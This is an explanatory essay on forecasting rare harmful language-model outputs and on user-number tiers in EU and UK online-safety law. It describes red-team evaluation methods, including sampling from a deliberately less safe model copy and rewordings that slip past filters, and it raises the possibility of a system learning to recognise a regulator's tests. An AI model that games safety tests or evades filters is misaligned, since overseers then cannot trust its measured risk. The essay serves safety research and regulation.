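In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a test query will produce a harmful output, which they call the query's elicitation probability. If a model answers the same query 10,000 times and three answers are harmful, the elicitation probability is about 0.0003. This estimate gives more information than recording whether a single output was harmful, because two queries that both look safe in a single test can carry very different risks.

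The next step is to convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises as p rises. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to them:

ln(share of queries that score at least ψ) = aψ + b

They then extend the line to find the score that only one query in n would reach, where n is much larger than the number of queries tested. The formula p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) converts that score back into a probability.

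The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument for expecting this pattern in elicitation probabilities, so the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

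Suppose in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecast.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
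| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The measured probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and the forecasts are 10^−2.67, 10^−1.78 and 10^−1.19. Each exponent is two-thirds of the one before. So even when the riskiest query in a test almost never fails, the forecast for a much larger set can include a query that fails fairly often.

The same line also gives the share of queries above any chosen level of risk, and the chance that at least one output will be harmful. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 10,000 queries each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%.

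### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a real answer could give the same information in many different words.

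A simpler method, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk | 0.8 | 3.7 |
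| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The forecasts were more accurate with more test queries. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

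The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the bell curve's in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than forecast.

In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

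None of these tests came close to the billions of queries that a popular service receives. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line across six powers of ten, twice as many as the longest extrapolation in the paper. A slight bend in the true curve would cause a much larger forecasting error over that distance.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

Estimating elicitation probabilities from full answers takes a lot of compute, because a query may produce thousands of harmless answers before a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less compute.

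A short test can miss harm that appears when a model answers the same requests many times. Given 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so the short test did not reveal the difference in risk between the two models.

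To avoid collecting so many answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ wᵢhᵢ

Here k is the number of answers sampled, and hᵢ is 1 if answer i is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the original model produces answer i divided by the probability that the copy does.

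Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of these is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original. Of 500 answers sampled from the copy, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the researchers had sampled 500 answers from the original instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

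In tests by Angell and colleagues, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to give about the same estimates. The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms, because they checked their results against 10,000 answers per query from ordinary sampling. At a probability of one in 10,000, those would contain only about one harmful answer.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that importance sampling estimates can also become unstable when the unsafe copy seldom produces some of the harmful answers that the original can give. Suppose the original gives a certain kind of harmful answer once in 10,000 times, but the copy gives it only once in 100,000. A sample of 500 answers from the copy will almost certainly miss it. If one appears, it has a weight of 10 and adds 0.02 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true probability.

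The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested it on small open-weight models that answered one message at a time. They relied on other AI models to judge which answers were harmful.

### Where the number of queries matters

With an elicitation probability for each test query, Angell and colleagues can forecast the chance that at least one of n new queries will have a risk above some level τ:

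chance = 1 − F(τ)^n

F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of τ or less. If one query in 100,000 exceeds τ, the chance of receiving at least one such query is 1% for 1,000 queries, 63% for 100,000 and over 99.99% for a million. Once the tail of the distribution is known, the number of queries strongly affects this chance.

Angell and colleagues tested the formula on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using 30% of them to forecast the riskiest of the other 70%. The forecasts were close, but the test was easy because the researchers split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts. Also, if no test query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the formula's forecast is zero, however large n is. The line that Jones and colleagues draw is meant to allow forecasts beyond the riskiest test query.

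For misuse, n is very different from the number of users. Every query in Jones and colleagues' misuse tests was a simulated attempt to get dangerous information, so the n in their forecasts counts such attempts:

n = users × misuse rate × attempts per misuser

Suppose one service has 100 million users, and one in a million of them makes ten such attempts. Another has a million users, and one in 1,000 of them makes ten. The large service receives 1,000 attempts and the small one receives 10,000. If both run the model in the earlier example, the riskiest query has a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding on the large service and a one-in-460 chance on the small one.

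*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that an exchange will break a model's safety policy when a fraction η of its users are adversarial. If those users succeed in 5% of exchanges and other users never do, the chance is 0.05η, so a tenfold error in η causes a tenfold error in the result. The paper reports an average error of 2.6% for η down to one in 1,000, although the comparison figures were themselves uncertain by about 28%. Serious misusers may be far rarer than one in 1,000, and nobody can look up their true share before release.

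### Queries that nobody has asked yet

Jones's and Angell's teams both assume that future queries will resemble the ones in the test. That assumption can be fragile. When Angell's team had another AI model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested, the risk often changed by several powers of ten. For one request, the probability of a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 19%, a bigger change than the earlier table shows for a thousandfold increase in queries.

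Jones and colleagues did not study such changes. They suggest building tests from past use or a small trial release. This should work for harms that ordinary users cause, but it is less promising for fraud, because a gang may not join the trial and may change its requests once it learns what the finished model can do.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts artificially and search for those that cause the most extreme responses. Their method can estimate a rare probability from as few as 200 evaluations, but the estimate varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. They therefore describe the results as suitable for comparing models, not for estimating how often something will happen in real use. OpenAI has instead simulated realistic conversations, but Eshra and colleagues note that this becomes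 imprecise when events are rare enough. It is therefore hard for developers to use realistic queries and still observe many rare events.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's harmful outputs would not predict how much harm they cause, because that also depends on who receives them. A curious teenager and a criminal gang may get the same answer from a model, but only the gang is likely to use it.

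### How long people will keep trying

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from the people. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. Theirs is for an imaginary developer who worries that an AI assistant could help novices carry out a long project that causes large-scale harm. They calculate the expected yearly harm as

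R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage per success. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer works out R with and without the assistant, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper's printed formula for the case without AI contains the success curve for the case with AI, apparently by mistake.)

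The model represents safeguards as a delay. If they delay someone by two months, that person gets only as far in six months as they would have in four with an unrestricted assistant. In the following hypothetical example, 1,000 people make an attempt each year.

| Time people will spend | Attempts | Success without AI | Success with unrestricted AI | Success with AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
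| One month | 900 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Six months | 90 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two years | 10 | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| **Expected successes** | | **2.9** | **8.4** | **4.6** |

The unrestricted assistant adds 5.5 successes a year, and safeguards reduce this to 1.7. They work best against people who give up early. The ten most persistent people account for 18% of the added successes without safeguards and 47% with them, so good safeguards can leave the remaining risk more concentrated.

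The formula doesn't include the number of users, so a service could grow from 10 million users to 100 million without changing R, unless the new users included people who would make an attempt. Clymer and colleagues do mention that size can have an indirect effect, because a larger pool of people may find and share weaknesses in the safeguards after release.

The model by Clymer and colleagues makes six simplifying assumptions, including that the number of attempts is fixed, that attempts don't influence each other, and that AI changes the risk only by changing how much time a project takes. They acknowledge that some of the six are false, but argue that a developer can allow for this by choosing cautious values. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A fixed number of attempts would be a poor assumption for fraud, since cheaper conversations would probably lead to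 more attempts.

Using one average damage figure for every success can also distort the estimate. Suppose that in the example, the most persistent people do $100 million of damage per success and everyone else does $1 million. Without AI, the average is about $69 million per success. Multiplying this by the 5.5 successes that unrestricted AI adds gives $381 million of added harm. The true figure is $104.5 million, because most of the extra successes come from people who do less damage. If AI mainly helped the most persistent people, the estimate would be too low.

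These projects take long enough that a developer has time to react. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, and the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit. Their hypothetical developer promises to respond within one month. They warn that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm, which is true of a deepfake that takes one sentence to request.

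### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply similar reasoning to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first used incident reports, case studies and expert reviews to estimate the factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks.

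Nine cybersecurity experts answered that question for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their reasons, and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five imaginary experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. A computer then repeatedly drew values at random from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of possible losses for each scenario.

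In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in autumn 2025 increased the expected loss. The factor that contributed most varied among these scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Murray and colleagues compared the factors on a logarithmic scale. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers, leaves attempts unchanged, raises the chance of success by 50% and raises damage by 20%, the expected loss becomes 3.6 times as large. On the logarithmic scale, attackers account for 54% of that growth, success for 32% and damage for 14%. A trial that measured only the chance of success would miss about two-thirds of the increase.

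The finding that no factor dominates depends heavily on the simulated experts. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a loss has no such limit.

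In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Some of the simulated experts said that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the apparent reduction arose because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average.

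Murray and colleagues think damage per attack is probably heavy-tailed and that modelling the tail separately would improve the estimates. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. AI agents have become much better at hacking since the study, so the capability level it calls "current" is out of date.

### Two AI models and three groups of fraudsters

Suppose a developer wants to compare two AI models, A and B, that could help criminals commit fraud by posing as someone the victim trusts and asking for a payment. The numbers in this example are invented.

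| | Casual offenders | Skilled offenders | Organised gangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |
| Attempts a year by each | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Success without AI | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Success with model A | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| Success with model B | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Loss per success | $500 | $5,000 | $200,000 |

Model A writes convincing messages and helps beginners most, as AI did in the phishing experiment. Model B runs complicated schemes that are useful only to people with staff and a way to launder money. The gangs succeed less often than skilled individuals because they choose harder targets.

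The added harm from each group is the product of the number of offenders, the attempts each makes, the rise in the success rate and the loss per success. With model A, for example, casual offenders make 100,000 attempts and succeed in 3,000 more of them, with a loss of $500 per success, so the added harm is $1.5 million.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Added by casual offenders | $1.5 million | $0 |
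| Added by skilled offenders | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Added by gangs | $0 | $40 million |
| **Total added harm** | **$4 million** | **$42.5 million** |
| **Average uplift per offender** | **2.9 percentage points** | **0.05 percentage points** |

Model A has nearly 60 times the average uplift of model B, but model B adds more than ten times as much harm. Weighting the average by attempts would still put model A higher, at 2.1 points against 0.4, because the average doesn't measure how much each success harms the victim.

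The number of people using each model has not mattered so far because the table covers only people who already commit fraud. But an easy tool might also create new offenders. Each new casual offender using model A would steal $200 a year on average, so it would take 192,500 of them to close the gap with model B. That would be one user in 2,600 if model A had 500 million users, which is conceivable, but one in 26 if it had five million. The number of users could therefore determine which model does more harm, but only if enough of model A's users start committing fraud because of it.

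The least certain input is probably the average loss when a gang succeeds. Murray's experts disagreed most about inputs that were quantities, as this one is, and a few huge thefts may dominate the average.

| Gangs' average loss per success | Harm added by model A | Harm added by model B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $4 million | $6.5 million |
| $200,000 | $4 million | $42.5 million |
| $2 million | $4 million | $402.5 million |

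The estimate for model B changes about sixtyfold, but B remains more harmful unless the average loss falls below $7,500. So the developer could be confident about the ranking while knowing very little about the total.

The ranking is much more sensitive to the assumption that model A doesn't help gangs. If model A raised their success rate from 2% to just under 3%, the two models would add equal harm. A study would need about 3,800 attempts with AI and 3,800 without to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 3% at the 5% significance level. A developer who tested only beginners would have no evidence about how much the model helps gangs.

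Because of the heavy tail, harm in most years would also fall below the average. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 successful gang frauds bring in $100,000 and one brings in $100 million, for an average of about $200,000. Model B leads to 200 more successes a year, with an 18% chance that at least one is a $100 million theft. In the other 82% of years, the gangs' added harm is $20 million, half the forecast. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain amount. In this example, a developer who accepted at most a 10% yearly chance of adding a $100 million theft would release model A and hold back model B.

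## Legal tiers based on user numbers

A developer can forecast harm by testing its model and estimating who would misuse it. Lawmakers writing one rule for thousands of services seldom have such forecasts, but they can require every service to count its users. Laws in the EU and Britain therefore include size tiers, which place extra duties on a service when its user count passes a threshold.

### The EU's 45 million threshold

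The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes basic duties on every online intermediary and heavier ones on platforms and marketplaces. The heaviest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) explains that these services have extra duties because they can cause risks to society that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller services, and because their failures can affect many people in several countries.

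Services publish their own user counts every six months, and the Commission relies on them (Euronews, 2025). Once the Commission designates a service, the company must assess and reduce its systemic risks every year, and reassess them before launching any feature likely to affect them critically. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, minors and public security. The company must also arrange independent audits and share data with approved researchers.

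ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in this tier when the Commission designated it on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly EU users in the six months to 31 March, according to Creatives Unite.

ChatGPT had been far above the threshold for some time. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it passed 120 million EU users in late 2025, but people disagreed about whether a chatbot could be a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued that ChatGPT was partly a search engine and that it raised concerns about illegal content, democracy and public health as serious as those raised by services already in the tier. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* settles the question by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because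 it can search the web.

### Britain's three categories

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 uses both user numbers and functions to categorise services. The UK Government's *Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B Threshold Conditions Regulations 2025* set the thresholds. On 10 July 2026, Ofcom, the communications regulator, published its *Register of categorised services*, which lists the services that meet them.

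| Category | Monthly UK users | Required function | Services listed | Main extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 34 million, or over 7 million if users can also forward or share posts | An algorithm that affects which posts people see | 11 | Offer identity checks and content filters, prevent fraudulent adverts, follow own terms of service, publish transparency reports |
| 2A | Over 7 million | General search engine | 4 | Prevent fraudulent adverts, keep fuller risk records, publish transparency reports |
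| 2B | Over 3 million | Private messages between users | 24 | Publish transparency reports |

The user numbers are averages over six months. Category 2B includes the food delivery service Uber Eats, the exercise app Strava and the parenting forum Mumsnet, because each has more than 3 million UK users and lets them message one another. ChatGPT is in Category 2A, but only for its search function. Ofcom has not found that the extra duties apply to the rest of the chatbot, so they may not cover a scam script that it writes without searching the web.

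### User numbers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Article 51 includes a model in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also add a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent.

To make that decision, the Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the European Union law. Five of them, such as the number of parameters and benchmark results, concern the model itself. The other two concern its reach. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

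A model with 10,000 business users therefore meets one criterion, but the Commission still has to weigh the rest before the model enters the class. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, changed several other annexes but not this one.

The computing threshold is easier to apply but goes out of date quickly. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it.

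### The British dispute over small, risky services

In May 2023, while the Online Safety Bill was before the House of Lords, the Conservative peer Baroness Morgan of Cotes proposed adding the words "significant risk of harm" to its rules on thresholds. Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023) reproduces the explanatory note, which describes some platforms with few users as "hubs for extreme hateful content". According to Carnegie UK's *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill*, the government replied that the largest platforms have the highest reach and the most power over public debate. Morgan withdrew the proposal.

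The bill required a Category 1 service to meet a threshold for size "and" one for functions. Morgan then proposed replacing "and" with "or". Carnegie UK, which campaigned for the change, argued that it would let Ofcom include smaller sites and tie the rules more closely to risk. Parliament accepted the idea. Ofcom's *Categorisation* (2024) explains that, under the final Act, a service can qualify for Category 1 through a condition about user numbers or one about functions.

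The Act allowed thresholds without a minimum size but didn't require them. Ofcom recommended a minimum number of users for every category, and the government adopted Ofcom's figures a year later. The Act required ministers to consider how "easily, quickly and widely" posts spread on a service. Ofcom found that recommendation algorithms and sharing buttons contribute most to that spread, and that both have more effect on services with more users.

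User numbers are a sensible way to predict how far a post will spread, but they are poor at identifying the sources of misuse. Someone can upload a deepfake model to a small site where no post goes viral, and thousands of people can download it and publish the deepfakes they make elsewhere.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, made the opposite complaint in 2025, when it asked the High Court to overturn the Category 1 thresholds because they could cover a large service with little misuse. Johnson (2025), the judge in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology*, recorded that about 26 million people in Britain use Wikipedia each month. In 2024, the foundation received 664 takedown requests across all its projects and had to comply with four. TikTok received 375,899 reports of illegal content and removed 63,723 items.

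These figures exaggerate the difference, because Wikipedia's volunteers remove most bad edits before anyone makes a formal request. Half of such edits disappear within 61 seconds. Still, the government did not challenge the evidence that Wikipedia is a low-risk site.

MLex's *Wikipedia loses UK categorization challenge to Online Safety Act* (2025) reports that Johnson rejected all four of the foundation's arguments on 11 August 2025, but warned that the decision was not a "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia. Ofcom has since put Wikipedia on a list of "emerging" Category 1 services, which have no extra duties. Wikipedia has far more than 7 million UK users, so Ofcom must have concluded that it lacks the required combination of functions. The DSA has no such condition, and Wikipedia has been in its top tier since 2023.

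Category 1 may not do much about deepfakes on a site such as 4chan. Its duties replaced an earlier plan to protect adults from content that is legal but harmful, and most of them concern filters, identity checks and free speech. They suit the campaigners' original worry about hateful posts. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent is a crime in Britain, so the duties on illegal content cover it, and those apply to services of every size.

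### Enforcement against small services

Ofcom explains in its *FAQs* (2026) that it can't add a small service to the register, however risky, but can still investigate and fine it. All services the Act covers must deal with illegal content and, where relevant, content harmful to children.

Undress.cc is a "nudification" site that makes people in photos appear naked. In November 2025, Ofcom fined the company that runs it £50,000 for not checking visitors' ages and £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information (Ofcom, 2025). Ofcom treated the site as a source of pornography that children could reach, and did not penalise it for making deepfakes of people who hadn't consented.

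An age check does not protect an adult whose picture another adult uploads. The company blocked visitors with British internet addresses soon after the investigation began, which probably reduced the number of British users. But someone in another country could still use the site to make a fake nude image from a photo of a person in Britain.

Ofcom has also provisionally decided that 4chan failed to comply with its duties. If a company fails to introduce the required age checks, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw their services, or internet providers to block the site. These measures matter because a small foreign company may ignore a fine.

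Enforcement has continued since the register came out. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 and announced that a file-sharing service had agreed to improve its protections against child abuse material.

Size can influence enforcement even where the law sets no threshold. When Ofcom opened investigations into 20 pornography sites in November 2025, it chose them by risk of harm and took particular account of their user numbers. A regulator with limited staff has to prioritize, but if it always begins with the most popular sites, it may take a long time to reach a nudification site with 20,000 users.

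### The case for size tiers

User numbers are the best available measure of some harms. If a recommendation algorithm makes each user slightly more anxious or slightly worse informed, the total harm grows with the number of users. Fraudulent adverts are similar, because a platform's users are the fraudsters' targets. Britain's duty to prevent such adverts applies only to services in Categories 1 and 2A, which is probably one of the most sensible uses of a size threshold.

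Large companies can also afford compliance more easily. Suppose audits, risk assessments and a compliance team cost €5 million a year. A service with 50 million users would pay 10 cents per user, while one with 50,000 users would pay €100 per user and probably close. Even Wikimedia told the High Court that it did not see how it could reasonably manage the Category 1 duties.

A user count is relatively easy to check. Ofcom compared companies' answers with its own research and outside data, without having to read private messages or decide how much harm a post had done. The DSA's threshold also let the Commission act quickly on the shopping site Temu, which entered the EU market in April 2023 and joined the top tier about a year later.

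Exact thresholds still produce arbitrary results for services close to them. Roblox declared 46.6 million EU users, and XNXX, a pornography site, is on the list at exactly 45 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. If 4% of Roblox's users were duplicates, its true total would be 44.7 million, below the 45 million threshold, but the risk to children on Roblox would be the same.

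The Commission concluded in 2025 that the threshold was "well calibrated" to catch services that may cause systemic harm, citing the speed of designation and the variety of services in the tier, including social networks, shops, app stores and pornography sites. These are good signs that the procedure works, but a test of the threshold would compare harm on services above and below 45 million users.

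Defenders of size tiers can reply that services below the threshold still have duties. A small site in the EU or Britain must deal with illegal content, and a size tier only decides which services must do more. How well this works depends on whether these shared duties address the right harm and whether someone enforces them. The Undress.cc case gives reason to doubt that they address the right harm.

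### Five services and their tiers

The table compares the tiers of five services with evidence of misuse from earlier sections.

| Service | Size tier | Evidence of misuse | Did the tier match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with Grok | Top EU tier since April 2023; UK Category 1 since July 2026 | Roughly 2 to 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks | Yes, but it didn't prevent the images |
| ChatGPT | Top EU tier since August 2026; UK Category 2A for search only | Scammers and propagandists used it, but it refused sexualised photo edits in a test | Partly |
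| Civitai | None | Tens of thousands of models that imitate real people | No |
| 4chan | None | 24,105 sexual deepfakes on one board in 41 days | No |
| Undress.cc | None | Undressing people in photos is its purpose; number of images unknown | No |

The tiers missed three of the five services in the table, but this doesn't show how often the tiers fail in general, because the table includes only services that are well known or on which somebody had already documented misuse. A random sample of small websites would consist mostly of harmless ones that the tiers correctly leave out.

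The tiers also look much better when we count images instead of services. In Genevieve Oh's count from early January 2026, Grok produced between 94% and 99% of the sexualised images, depending on how we read the figure for the next five sites, which produced the rest. Counting private images from undressing apps would reduce Grok's share by an unknown amount, but a regulator who watched only the largest platforms would have seen nearly all of the visible abuse that week.

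Being in the top tier did not prevent the abuse on X. Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations* reports that the Commission put the platform, then called Twitter, in that tier on 25 April 2023. That was 32 months before Grok began editing photos there. X therefore already had a duty to assess the risks of important new functions before launching them, but users still made millions of sexualised images within days. The response might have been slower or weaker without the tier, but there is no comparable platform outside it to test this.

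ChatGPT only partly fits its tier, because the two laws classify it by its search function. The scammers and influence operations that OpenAI has banned mostly used it to write, translate and plan. The number of people who use its search function is a poor predictor of how many misuse it in these ways, and an even worse predictor of how much money they steal.

### Other possible triggers

Lawmakers could attach duties to something closer to misuse than a user count. Each of the main options has its own blind spots.

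| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Main costs | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Powerful models, before anyone misuses them | Small specialised tools | Tests that go out of date | Train just below the threshold |
| Function | Risky features on services of any size | Differences in safeguards | Duties for many harmless apps | Rename or split up the feature |
| Safeguards | Services that accept requests others refuse | Models that people run privately | Repeated tests and legal disputes | Block only the regulator's test requests |
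| Observed misuse rate | Services that attract misusers | Undetected misuse and the first victims | Reviews of private conversations | Look for less misuse |
| High-volume accounts | Persistent misusers and resellers | One-off misuse and single large frauds | Checks on innocent heavy users | Spread activity over many accounts |

A capability threshold suits dangers that come only from the most advanced models, but it is almost useless against deepfakes. Making a LoRA file for a new face takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, assuming a hobbyist's graphics card performs 100 trillion operations a second for the 15 minutes needed. That is roughly 100 million times fewer than the AI Act's threshold.

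Outsiders can easily observe a service's functions, and a law could list the ones that criminals want most, such as cloning a voice or editing photos of real people. But Grok and ChatGPT could both edit photos, and the large difference in visible abuse came from what each refused to do. Companies may also respond to such a law by removing useful features. Wikimedia told the High Court that it might have to disable some functions, or turn away three-quarters of its British readers, to stay out of Category 1.

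The EU recently based its rule for one kind of misuse on safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act has banned companies from offering AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as general systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without major technical changes and the company lacks reasonable and adequate measures to stop them. The ban has no minimum number of users, so it covers a site like Undress.cc even if the site has only a hundred.

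The preamble to the European Union law limits the ban to genitals, breasts, buttocks and similar intimate parts, or sexually explicit activity, and excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal those parts. Many of the pictures that Grok posted in January showed women in bikinis, so the ban probably wouldn't cover them. It would cover the nudity that Grok's separate app and website could still produce. The ban is harder to apply to Civitai, which mostly hosts models that other people made.

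To enforce such a rule, a regulator has to test whether the safeguards work. If the system refuses all 300 prohibited requests in a test, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar requests would succeed, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This confidence extends only to similar requests, because one clever rewording can get past a filter that stopped the other 300. A company might also learn to recognise the regulator's tests, so the regulator would need to keep changing its accounts and wording.

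Setting tiers by observed misuse rate can punish companies that are better at detecting misuse, even though the rate seems the most direct measure. Suppose two services each have a million users. The first has 1,000 misusers and catches 80% of them, so it reports 800. The second has 2,000 misusers and catches 10%, so it reports 200. The second service reports a quarter as many misusers as the first but has twice as many. A regulator could avoid this by paying independent auditors to review random samples of conversations from both services, but the auditors would then read the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

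Checks on high-volume accounts would affect fewer people, and they make sense where a small group does most of the posting, as the supersharers did on Twitter. They would have been less effective against Grok's deepfakes, many of which came from accounts with a single confirmed case. They would have been useless against the Arup fraud, which needed only one video call.

Many heavy users do no harm. Suppose a service with 100 million users checks the most active 0.1%, or 100,000 accounts. If it has 1,000 serious misusers and half of them are in that group, 99.5% of the people it checks are innocent. BLN, an anonymous volunteer and a claimant in the Wikimedia case, has made almost 140,000 edits. BLN's account would stand out in a search for unusual activity, but BLN is an administrator who helps remove false information and deal with disruptive accounts.

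The type of check matters because a short automated review of an account's output places little burden on its owner. A passport requirement would burden BLN much more, because people on hostile websites have threatened Wikipedia's administrators, including BLN. Determined misusers could also easily evade a volume limit. A gang with 76,000 accounts could send 100 messages from each, or 7.6 million in total, without using any one account heavily.

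### Combining size with evidence

A law could combine these triggers by using a service's size to decide what it has to report, and evidence about the most harmful misuse to decide what safeguards it needs.

A size threshold suits reporting requirements because much of the cost of reporting is the same for small and large services, and large services have more to report. The largest services would publish how much harm their worst operators did and how much misuse the services had probably missed. Small services would keep basic records and answer the regulator's questions.

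Safeguards would depend on how a service could contribute to serious harm, whatever its size. Evidence of this could come from tests of its filters, complaints by victims, police investigations or the large services' audits. For the most dangerous abilities, regulators would need estimates of tail uplift before release, because they shouldn't wait for victims.

Suppose two photo-editing apps, one with 100 million users and one with 50,000, each receive 300 test requests to undress consenting volunteers in photos. The large app refuses them all, and the small one complies with 240. Under the mixed rule, the small app has to block such requests or close, but it doesn't need a large compliance department. The large app can keep its current filters for now, but it has to publish regular audits.

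Size still affects how strong a safeguard should be. If people send the large editor 100,000 such requests a month, a safeguard with a failure rate just under 1% could let through almost 1,000 images. To keep that number below ten, the failure rate has to be less than one in 10,000, and the company would need about 30,000 test requests without a failure to be 95% confident of that. At a 1% failure rate, a small editor that gets 100 attempts a month would produce about one image. The strength needed depends on the number of attempts rather than users, though large services will often have more of both.

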